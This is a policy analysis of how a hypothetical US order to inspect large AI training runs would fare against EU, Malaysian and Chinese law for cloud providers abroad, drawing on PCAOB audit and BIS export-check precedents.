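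A recent judgment suggests that Chinese courts would support such a claim. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, is on a US list of companies that cannot receive many American goods without a licence. Its Hong Kong subsidiary hired the shipping line Ocean Network Express to carry its products, but the line refused because of US export controls. The Shanghai Maritime Court awarded damages under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, although the contract specified Singapore law and neither party was a mainland company, according to Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026). China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026. A data centre that cut off a Chinese developer to comply with US rules could face a similar lawsuit, even if its contract excluded Chinese law.

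Beijing could also intervene before a developer goes abroad. Decree 837 restricts the movement of capital, technology, data and technical staff out of China, according to Stan. Officials could use it to stop a leading developer from training in Malaysia, or to allow the training only if the developer kept its most valuable work in China. That would be simpler than protecting the weights once they were on a foreign company's machines.

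China's power to punish a data centre operator depends on what the operator owns in China. Mei calls enforcement "largely symbolic" against European companies with no assets there, and the same should be true of a purely Malaysian operator. Losing its supply of American chips would be a greater risk for that operator. Microsoft and Amazon have employees, revenue and partnerships in China, so China could retaliate against them for helping US inspectors in Malaysia, even though Article 36 does not protect the data there.

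## Four training runs under a US inspection order

No US agency has ordered a general inspection of training runs, so the order considered here is hypothetical. Suppose Congress passes a statute that expressly applies abroad, and the Commerce Department uses it to send every provider an order with three demands:

1. Name every customer whose training runs may exceed 10²⁶ operations.
2. Report those customers' usage measurements: chips, hours, power and network traffic.
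3. Let a federal inspector examine the code, logs and weights of each run.

The order is routine. Officials have no evidence that any particular run is dangerous, and providers may tell their customers about the order. The statute binds American companies wherever their machines are, but courts may weigh foreign law. Foreign operators must accept the same demands to get a new licence for American chips.

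Four developers each rent 20,000 H100s for 150 days, which at 40% utilisation comes to about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations:

- A San Francisco developer rents from Microsoft in an ordinary cloud region in Sweden.
- A French developer with no American business rents in Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg. It uses confidential computing on every chip and keeps its own keys.
- The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company rents from a Malaysian operator in Johor.
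- A Shanghai developer rents on Azure in mainland China, which Microsoft's partner 21Vianet runs.

| Run | Demand | Can the provider comply? | Does US law reach the provider? | Does host law or contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Names | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Usage | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Sweden | Inspection | Only for data it can decrypt | Yes, and the developer too | Probably for Microsoft, mostly not for the developer |
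| Brandenburg | Names | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Brandenburg | Usage | Mostly | Yes | Only if the figures are a trade secret |
| Brandenburg | Inspection | No | Yes, but Amazon has no keys | Probably |
| Johor | Names | Only the customer it knows of | Through chip licences | Not Malaysian policy, but the contract may and Beijing could |
| Johor | Usage | Yes, if it owns the chips | Through chip licences | Same as for names |
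| Johor | Inspection | Only for data it can decrypt | Only if it accepts inspection in a licence | The contract probably does, and Beijing could |
| Shanghai | Names | 21Vianet can, Microsoft probably cannot | Hardly | Yes, without Chinese approval |
| Shanghai | Usage | 21Vianet can, Microsoft probably cannot | Hardly | Yes, without Chinese approval |
| Shanghai | Inspection | 21Vianet can in part | Hardly | Yes, without Chinese approval |

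### How many customers the order would name

The demand for names looks modest, but much depends on the words "may exceed". A provider does not know how busy a customer's chips were or which number format the customer used, so a cautious one would assume full speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest cluster that could cross the threshold in 150 days is

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 12.96 × 10⁶) ≈ 7,800 H100s.

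In 8-bit arithmetic, the number of chips is about 3,900. A customer with 3,900 chips that trained in 16-bit at a realistic 40% utilisation would perform only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, but the provider would still have to name it. The provider would also have to name a company that used its chips only to answer users' questions with a finished model. European customers who had trained nothing would therefore appear on a US government list of possible frontier developers. A narrower order, such as one assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, would leave most of them off the list but miss a developer that ran its chips unusually well.

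### The American developer in Sweden

Microsoft could name the San Francisco developer and report its chip hours without much legal risk. The developer would have little basis for objecting to its own government knowing the size of its cluster.

US officials can order the developer to show them the run, which avoids putting Microsoft under conflicting obligations. The developer's engineers can already open the code, logs and weights from San Francisco. Article 32 of the Data Act does not bind customers, and no promise by Microsoft stops a developer from disclosing its own secrets. Inspection through Microsoft would be much harder, because Microsoft may not be able to decrypt the files and Article 32 requires it to prevent disclosures that would conflict with European law.

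The GDPR may still restrict sending personal data from the training set or the logs to the inspector. An inspector who wanted to visit the machines would also need Sweden's permission, because a state may not carry out official acts on another state's territory without consent. The inspector can avoid needing that permission by working from the developer's office.

The inspector could still use Microsoft's records to check what the developer disclosed. If the developer presented a run on 5,000 chips and Microsoft's invoices showed 20,000, the inspector would know to ask about the other 15,000.

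### The French developer in Brandenburg

Confidential computing and the staffing rules in Brandenburg do little to hide the customer's name or the size of its cluster. Amazon's German company has both pieces of information and could probably report them lawfully, unless the developer had kept the cluster secret and could show that its size was commercially valuable. Amazon would lose only some more detailed measurements, such as memory in use.

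A US court could order Amazon to produce the code, logs and weights, but Amazon would have only encrypted data. Even if Amazon could read the data, European law would probably forbid such a routine disclosure. Evidence that this run was dangerous would strengthen the American case under both US and European law, but Amazon still could not decrypt the files.

US officials could turn to the developer, as in the Swedish case, but an American court would probably lack jurisdiction because this developer is French and sells nothing to Americans. Officials could also ask a court to make Amazon change its software so that Amazon could read the customer's memory, much as the FBI tried to make Apple change its software in 2016. That would put Amazon in a worse position than the original order, because the change would weaken a protection Amazon has promised to every customer of the service, and Article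 32 requires providers to take measures against this kind of access.

None of the twelve results in the table combines a clear ability to comply, a clear American duty and a clear European prohibition. The French developer would come closest if it moved from Brandenburg to Microsoft's ordinary region in Sweden and did without confidential computing. Microsoft's engineers can access a customer's running work when a repair requires it, so an American judge could find that Microsoft had control. European law would probably still forbid the disclosure. The conflict is sharpest in ordinary regions like this one, which also hold most of the chips. Confidential computing therefore protects the provider as well as the customer, because a company that cannot read the weights does not have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law.

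### The Chinese-owned developer in Johor

This developer has a good reason to rent, because since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China. That requirement still applies, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Renting on this scale has also needed a licence since 19 November 2026, because the TPP of 20,000 H100s is about 26 times the threshold.

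The operator therefore already depends on US government permission. A run that began on 1 October 2026 would end on 28 February 2027, but operators that were already serving such customers must have a licence by 17 February to continue. The operator would need one for the last eleven days, and BIS could make inspection a condition of the licence without a court order.

The operator might not be able to name the real customer. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor run by the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. In an arrangement like this, the building's owner could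 name its tenant but might not know whose work the tenant was doing.

Usage measurements depend on the same division of roles. In a colocation facility, the operator owns the building, the power supply and the cooling, while the tenants bring their own servers. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) argues that counting only the big cloud companies' own sites understates the Chinese presence in Malaysia. Once colocation is included, Chinese workloads may rival or exceed American ones. The operator can meter a tenant's electricity but has no invoices for chip hours. A steady 25 megawatts would power about 20,000 H100s with their servers, but newer chips would do far more computing on the same power. The order would therefore have to reach the tenant as well as the operator.

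Malaysia itself is unlikely to object. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the new American restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Six days earlier, he had said that Malaysia was considering a law to let its government monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The country has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts approved American investment there at about RM60 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

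Letting an American official read a customer's code goes further than supporting American chip controls, and Malaysia has not said whether it would allow it. The operator's contract with the developer probably promises confidentiality. Beijing could also declare the order improper under Decree 835 and forbid the operator to help, though an operator with no assets in China would risk little by disobeying.

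The legal position changes if the provider is American. Spectra's *Powering Southeast Asia’s data center boom*, an article in a company magazine, mentions a multibillion-dollar partnership in Johor between the American cloud company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. US law would reach Oracle directly, without a licence condition.

### The Shanghai developer on Azure

Microsoft could do little to comply with an order about this run. 21Vianet, which Microsoft does not own, signs the contract, keeps the account records and runs the machines. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids 21Vianet to hand over any of the data without approval. The order would fail in all three respects, but Microsoft would not have the dilemma it has in Sweden, because US law does not require a company to produce data it does not control.

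If 21Vianet wanted to buy H200s for Azure, Washington would still require a list of remote users under BIS's January 2026 rule. 21Vianet would probably need Beijing's consent to supply that list, so either government could stop the sale.

A frontier run on Azure in China is unlikely in any case, because 21Vianet's parent company, VNET, has a much larger site for such work in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the site's chips, which are probably made by Huawei. An order to Microsoft would not affect a run there.

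### What each choice would cost the provider

A provider that receives the order can comply, refuse, ask the customer to consent or end the service.

Microsoft would lose almost nothing by complying in the American developer's case. Amazon could hand over the French developer's name and chip hours with little risk of a fine, but doing so would damage a product it sells as protection from foreign governments. If Amazon found a way to hand over the weights, it could face a trade-secrets lawsuit from the developer and a Data Act penalty, the size of which depends on national law. If the data included personal information, the GDPR's maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover would apply. 21Vianet would risk a fine of up to 5 million yuan and, much worse, the loss of its licence to operate.

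Refusal can quickly become expensive for an American company. The Chinese banks' fine of $50,000 a day looks small next to this rental, which brings in

20,000 × 24 × $2 = $960,000 a day.

But judges can impose a fine that grows each day. In February 2023 Judge Beryl Howell, who had also ruled against the Chinese banks, held Twitter in contempt for its delay in handing over data from Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 and doubled every day. Twitter complied three days late and paid $350,000. On the same schedule, the daily fine for Amazon or Microsoft would exceed a day's rental income on day six. By day twelve the total would be about $205 million, more than the $144 million the whole 150-day rental would earn.

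A Malaysian operator could lose its supply of chips, though it would not have to fear a contempt fine. In late November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending them American technology without a licence. Tan reported that Malaysia's investment agency then prepared to advise every data centre operator in the country not to host these companies, lease them space or serve them. A blacklisted company in Johor could therefore lose its premises as well as its suppliers. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International as located in Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry said this Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant there.

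The customer's consent would solve more problems than any other choice. It would remove the breach of contract and most of the trade-secret objection, and when the customer holds the keys, it is the only way to reach the content without altering the system. It would not make the transfer of other people's personal data lawful under the GDPR. It also would not help 21Vianet, which needs its government's approval even if the Shanghai developer consents. The French developer might see no reason to agree, because it has no American customers to lose and its trade secrets would go to a government whose companies compete with it. A provider could offer a discount or make consent a condition of renting, but a developer with a choice would then probably rent elsewhere.

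Ending the service formally satisfies both governments because nobody discloses anything, although a customer cut off mid-contract could sue. If the provider ended the French developer's contract on day 100, it would lose 50 days' rent, or $48 million, unless it found another tenant. The developer could limit its own loss by resuming the run on other machines from the latest copy of the weights, since developers save copies throughout a run. US export controls would probably not prevent that. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights.

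The officials who wanted to inspect the run might lose the most. At 40% utilisation, the first provider would have hosted about 0.68 × 10²⁶ operations and the second would host 0.34 × 10²⁶. A cautious second provider would still name the customer, because 20,000 chips running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 50 days. But the narrower order assumed 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, so neither part of the run would reach the threshold. Such an order would have helped the developer avoid detection by driving it from one provider to another.

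In the Johor case, the operator may be most likely to end the service, because it needs chips more than it needs one customer. Many operators have relied on Chinese demand, though. A source who had managed a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen" under the new rules. Some operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. That was on 13 November, before the rule took effect, and investors were also reacting to the smuggling investigation. Operators that serve social media and online shopping companies may lose less.

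### Whether sovereign clouds would become a refuge

Most developers would gain little by moving to a sovereign cloud to escape inspection. An American company is subject to American law wherever it trains, and a foreign company that sells its model to Americans would probably come under the bills now in Congress. A sovereign cloud could hide a run from the US government only if the developer, like the French company in Brandenburg, had no significant American business.

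Such a developer would also need enough chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other public information. It expresses their capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table shows how long each site would need for 10²⁶ operations if all its chips worked on one run, with each H100-equivalent running at 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed.

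| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | SpaceX | 2 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 584,000 | Unknown | 5 days |
| Microsoft Narvik, expected by the end of 2026 | Norway | 265,000 | Probably Nscale | 11 days |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 123,000 | Possibly ByteDance | 24 days |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | Huawei | 36 days |
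| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | 51,000 | CoreWeave | 57 days |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 32,000 | Alibaba | 91 days |

The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, but American companies also own computing power abroad. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total American share is higher because that figure leaves out companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave.

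#### Europe

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power. American companies use or own much of it. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a site where an American provider owns the chips and OpenAI may use them. The larger site at Narvik was still under construction when Epoch AI last checked in August. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists the British company Nscale as the likely owner of the chips there and Microsoft as the likely user. Norway is outside the EU, so Article 32 of the Data Act would protect data there only if Norway adopted the Act under its agreement with the EU.

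Public computing capacity in the EU is split among smaller sites. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025) says each of the EU's 19 AI Factories would have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents. A training run could reach 10²⁶ operations in 117 days if it had a site of that size to itself, but the EU intends the sites for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies, which have to share them.

These figures make a European refuge for frontier training implausible at present, but a refuge for runs just above the legal threshold is more plausible. Epoch AI expects Narvik to provide 265,000 H100-equivalents from 92 megawatts at a cost of $3.5 billion. At that ratio, a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents would need about 7 megawatts and cost about $260 million. New chips probably gain more in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trained in 16-bit might need a bigger cluster, but a sovereign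 cloud company could still afford one. The threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations while the equipment needed to cross it gets smaller every year. European capacity is also growing. *Europe 2031* expects it to rise from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, though some of the projects behind that forecast may never be built.

Even then, the French developer would have escaped American inspection but would still have been subject to EU inspection. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can demand information about such models and evaluate them when their developers offer them in the EU. A developer that kept its model entirely to itself might avoid both systems.

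#### China

Mainland China offers better legal protection from US orders but has few chips to spare. *Europe 2031* puts China's share of world computing power at about 11% measured in electricity but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

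Epoch AI expects VNET's campus in China to grow to 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, and its *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 at Huawei's site in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes an older site that runs on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. As far as anyone knows, Chinese companies own all three sites, and an order to American providers would not reach them. A foreign developer that moved to one of these sites to avoid US inspectors would have to accept that Chinese security agencies can demand its data.

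The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the figure for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November after revising the chip types, while the estimate of the site's power hardly changed. An error of that size would not alter the comparison with the United States, but it shows how little satellite images reveal about the chips inside a building.

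#### Southeast Asia

Malaysia is a more plausible refuge than any sovereign cloud because of the size of its facilities. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a site in Johor with more than twice the capacity expected at Narvik, and does not identify who owns its chips. A developer could train there using a landlord and a local tenant as intermediaries, as Alibaba reportedly did through Speedmatrix. Malaysia offers much less legal protection than Brandenburg or Shanghai. The site runs on Nvidia chips, so its operator needs American permission to expand or to serve large Chinese customers, and the Malaysian government has told operators to respect the American rules. US officials may find it harder to identify who is training at the site than to get permission to ask about the run.

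## How audit and export-control inspectors gained access abroad

Two US regulators have faced similar problems in China. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, needed audit papers that China would not release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed to check whether Chinese buyers were using American technology as they had promised. Both agencies eventually gained access, largely because the United States began to penalise companies whose government refused it.

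### Why China kept the audit papers

Auditors keep the evidence behind a company's accounts in working papers, which include bank confirmations, stock counts and notes of interviews with managers. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read a sample of these papers to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and gave it authority over both US and foreign auditors of US-listed companies. George Botic, then the board's acting chair, said in a 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that Congress included foreign firms because a Senate committee feared that exempting them would leave "a significant loophole".

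Most countries agreed to terms with the American regulators, but China did not. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The law firm WilmerHale wrote in 2013 that China was forbidding its accounting firms to cooperate, mainly citing sovereignty and state secrets.

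The accounting firms were then in much the same position as a cloud provider that receives conflicting orders. In January 2014 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks, which had withheld papers from fraud investigations. The suspension never took effect, and the firms settled a year later for $500,000 each. By then the CSRC had begun to pass papers to the SEC.

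The PCAOB's negotiations with China progressed slowly. A 2013 memorandum created a channel for exchanging documents in investigations. Orrick's *The U.S. and China Reach Agreement on Audit Cooperation* (2022) mentions a further agreement in 2016 on a trial inspection of one mainland firm, but the PCAOB soon decided that China was not allowing enough access, and the talks stalled. By the CSRC's count, it had provided papers for 14 US-listed companies by April 2020, according to Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*. The PCAOB wanted to choose its own sample every year, which it could not do if China released papers one company at a time.

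### The threat of delisting

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from "completely" inspecting auditors. The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use those auditors. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares in the United States.

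The penalty fell on about 200 Chinese companies, together worth $1.3 trillion, that had no power to release the papers themselves. This gave them a strong reason to want Beijing to give way. They were unlikely to be able to raise as much money at home, since the Congressional Research Service put the American stock market at 2.6 times the size of the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined. The ban was also mandatory, so Beijing could not expect to avoid it by negotiating with SEC officials.

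In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In a statement published by China's State Council, the CSRC complained that the board's report did not present China's efforts objectively, but predicted that the regulators would find a solution. By late September 2022 the SEC had identified 163 Chinese companies, and trading bans could have started in 2024.

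### One agreement, two descriptions

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. They did not publish it, reportedly at China's request, and each side described it differently. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) said the board had "sole discretion" to choose what it inspected. The Chinese regulator said the two sides would "communicate and coordinate in advance". CFO Brew (2022) took this discrepancy to mean that Chinese officials might oversee the investigations.

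| Subject | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB chooses alone | Both sides plan inspections together |
| Working papers | Inspectors see everything and keep what they need | Chinese regulators collect the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | No redactions, with a "view only" procedure for some items | Special procedures for handling and using it |

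Both descriptions could be true if Chinese officials delivered the papers and attended the interviews but had no veto. This arrangement met the approval requirement in Chinese data law because a Chinese authority itself handed over the data. Hogan Lovells advised accounting firms not to answer the PCAOB directly without involving the CSRC or the finance ministry. Chinese officials told China Daily (2022) that passing papers through their side was a feasible way to protect information security.

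The CSRC also emphasised reciprocity. China Justice Observer's *China and U.S. Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* (2022) reports that the commission said the terms bind both sides equally, so Chinese regulators may inspect auditors in the United States. This was probably a minor concession for Washington, because American companies rarely list on mainland exchanges, but it allowed Beijing to present the agreement as cooperation between equals.

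### The first inspections

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. It inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to another PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB began with five audits, then added two in which the firms had assisted another lead auditor. It chose an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. It deliberately included types of companies that China had previously kept from inspectors, such as large state-owned enterprises.

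Inspectors read thousands of pages and reported no redactions. They tested whether they could take copies away by requesting one transfer of documents halfway through and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB also took testimony from witnesses it had named in August. On 15 December it withdrew its 2021 determination, and this reset the count towards a trading ban. Later that month, when the agreement was already working, Congress shortened the count from three years to two so that a new refusal would lead to a ban sooner.

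In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In those seven audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work, though the company's accounts were not necessarily wrong. The board said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results.

A failure rate of seven in eight suggests that the inspectors saw genuine papers, because firms that could have hidden their worst work would presumably have done so. The papers may still have been incomplete. Hogan Lovells points out that Chinese rules limit what a listed company may give its auditor, especially if it concerns state secrets, so some information may never reach the papers.

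Beijing could also shield its most sensitive companies from inspection by having them delist from US exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The Congressional Research Service noted that the PCAOB's first selection included no enterprises managed by the central government.

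### Where the agreement stands in 2026

The first two firms audited 40%, by market share, of the US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors. The PCAOB expected its inspections to cover 99% by the end of 2023. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records that it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023. In his 2025 speech, Botic said the board was in its fourth year of inspections and had reported critical findings at every firm.

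Botic also described a possible way around the inspections. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States that year by the time of the speech, and most used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors too, and Botic said it would examine this group closely. An AI developer might similarly avoid a strict provider by renting chips elsewhere.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched his inspectors work in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022 the Chinese side wanted the inspectors to operate from Hong Kong, so access seems to have widened. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB. It came as Washington was again scrutinising the agreement. The PCAOB's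 *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no determination in effect, but the board must reconsider the matter at least annually.

### The European route

European law also restricts the transfer of audit papers, and the PCAOB needed years to gain access. Under a 2006 EU directive, a member state may allow the transfer of papers to a foreign regulator only if the European Commission has declared that regulator "adequate". The Commission first declared the American authorities adequate in September 2010, for a limited time, and has renewed the decision since.

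Each national regulator must then make its own agreement with the PCAOB, based on reciprocity. Until Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, American law did not let the PCAOB share confidential inspection findings with foreign regulators, so it had little to offer in return. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, reached an agreement in January 2011, Germany in 2012 and France in 2013. Belgium followed in April 2021, four months after Congress passed the delisting law, which may have helped there too.

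In a joint inspection, PCAOB staff and the national regulator's staff examine the same accounting firm together. The directive normally requires papers to pass through the national regulator. It also limits what can leave:

- The papers must concern a company that has issued securities in the United States, or one that belongs to a group reporting there.
- The PCAOB must explain why it wants them and may use them only for supervising auditors.
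- The member state can refuse if the transfer would harm its sovereignty, security or public order.

Hogan Lovells adds that many of the PCAOB's agreements with foreign regulators restrict transfers of sensitive data and require the amount of data to be proportionate to the purpose.

The GDPR lets a public authority send personal data to a foreign counterpart under an administrative arrangement that gives the people concerned enforceable rights, if the national data-protection authority approves. In February 2021, the EDPB reviewed such an arrangement between France's audit regulator and the PCAOB. Only public bodies can use this route, so Microsoft could not use it to send a customer's logs from Sweden to Washington.

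Some European officials would prefer each side to rely on the other's inspections, and the Commission has described mutual reliance as the eventual goal. Botic cited a 2016 study in support of sending American inspectors anyway. The study, by the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux, found that audits tended to be better where the PCAOB had access, even in countries with a good regulator of their own.

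### Export-control checks in China

BIS runs roughly a thousand or more end-use checks a year worldwide. An officer may visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the company is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used for the stated purpose. For a shipment of AI chips, the officer could compare serial numbers with the export papers. Such a check can establish that 2,500 servers are in the right building, but it reveals very little about what they are computing.

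Under a 2004 understanding, BIS must send any request to visit a company in China to the Chinese commerce ministry, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. The ministry can therefore block a check by not scheduling it. Checks in China largely stopped for about two years during the pandemic.

BIS can respond by putting the buyer on its Unverified List, which names companies whose reliability it has been unable to confirm. Suppliers may still trade with a listed company, but they can no longer use exceptions that would let them ship certain goods without a licence. Before sending goods that never needed a licence, they must obtain a signed statement in which the buyer describes the intended use and agrees to cooperate with checks. Many suppliers stop selling to listed companies to avoid the trouble.

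In February 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 33 Chinese organisations to its Unverified List, including two units of the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics. The company's shares fell by more than 20% the next day. BIS removed one unit that October and the other in December, after checking them.

On 7 October 2022 BIS set deadlines for foreign governments to allow checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. BIS also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day. China's commerce ministry began to arrange visits, and about ten weeks later BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations that had passed their checks.

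Russia, by contrast, continued to prevent checks, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. The threat had little force because American sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already cut off most of the technology that Russia might have lost. Politics can also affect removals from the Unverified List. BIS took another 27 Chinese organisations off it in August 2023, days before the US commerce secretary flew to Beijing.

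### Why the host states agreed

Economic pressure best explains when China gave way. A role for Chinese officials and a narrow subject had been on offer since at least 2013 without producing regular inspections. China signed the agreement after Congress set a date for the first trading bans, and the commerce ministry resumed checks after BIS set its 60-day limit. The Congressional Research Service also thought the delisting law had probably prompted the agreement. The earlier case against the accounting firms produced some documents but no right to inspect, perhaps because it threatened a few auditors rather than Chinese companies worth $1.3 trillion.

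US pressure does not explain the form of access. China might well have accepted the delistings if the PCAOB had insisted on collecting audit papers without Chinese officials, because agreeing would have meant publicly giving up a legal principle. In Europe, where the United States applied less pressure, an exchange of information between regulators mattered more. The narrow scope of the inspections helped in both places. The CSRC could tell a domestic audience that the Americans were inspecting accountants, not Chinese companies, and that audit papers generally contain no state secrets.

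### How far a training run resembles an audit

The comparison works better for account records and usage measurements than for workload content. Invoices and chip hours are ordinary business records, much like the bank confirmations in an audit file, and a host state's regulator could collect them and pass them on.

Delay matters more when inspecting a training run than when inspecting an audit. An audit file is finished when the inspectors arrive, and American rules require auditors to keep it for seven years, so a delay of a few months changes nothing. A training run changes the model's weights about once a second, and the developer may delete logs and intermediate copies. Under BIS's timetable, a government could obstruct a check for 120 days before the company faced the Entity List, by which time a 150-day run would be four-fifths complete. The PCAOB's route was slower still. The first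 inspections in Hong Kong came 21 months after the delisting law, and the 20,000-chip cluster could have completed four such runs in that time.

Secrecy is a more serious difference. A leaked audit file might embarrass the company or weaken its negotiating position, but most of the file supports figures that the company publishes anyway, whereas anyone who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. The PCAOB insisted on its right to keep whatever it needed, and a developer would have far more reason to resist that term than an accounting firm had. The "view only" procedure for sensitive audit data is a better precedent, although an inspector cannot judge a trillion weights by looking at them and would have to run tests on them where they are stored.

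A local official in the room might also cause problems in an AI inspection that do not arise in an audit. A Chinese official who hears an inspector's questions about a bank loan learns little of strategic value, but an official who watches a safety test of a frontier model could learn how to make it do something dangerous, or how a foreign competitor trained it. The developer would then have to trust two governments with its secrets.

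China could agree to audit inspections partly because it could say that the audit papers held no state secrets and could withdraw any company whose papers did. It could not easily say the same of a leading AI model. If the United States demanded access to one, China could move the training run to Chinese machines, just as it allowed PetroChina to delist from New York. Inspectors would then have access only to the runs that worried them least.

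The United States also has less leverage over some developers than it had over listed companies. A company that sells shares in New York chose to enter the American market, and investors there have an interest in its accounts. The French developer in Brandenburg has no such connection. Washington could threaten to cut off chips to its provider, but that would punish an ally's industry and encourage European companies to buy elsewhere. The threat is much more credible in Johor, where the operator depends on American chips.

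## Ways to inspect a run without breaking the commitments

The worst conflicts arise when US officials ask a cloud provider for something that belongs to its customer. Officials could instead ask the developer, obtain consent in advance, work under an agreement with the host state, let the host state inspect, or accept signed technical evidence in place of access. The table compares these routes under the three laws that most restrict foreign access.

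| Route | Article 32 of the EU Data Act | GDPR | Article 36 of China's Data Security Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the developer | Does not apply to customers | Allows it if inspectors see no personal data | Requires approval |
| Advance consent or a chip condition | Mostly satisfied by the customer's consent | Still protects people named in the data | Requires approval |
| Agreement between states | Satisfied if the agreement covers safety inspections | Satisfied if the agreement includes safeguards | Satisfied if Beijing signs |
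| Host-state inspection | Does not apply to the inspecting authority | Allows results without personal data | Satisfied if Beijing passes on the results |
| Proof of agreed facts | Satisfied if the facts are not trade secrets | Satisfied if the facts are not personal | Requires approval |

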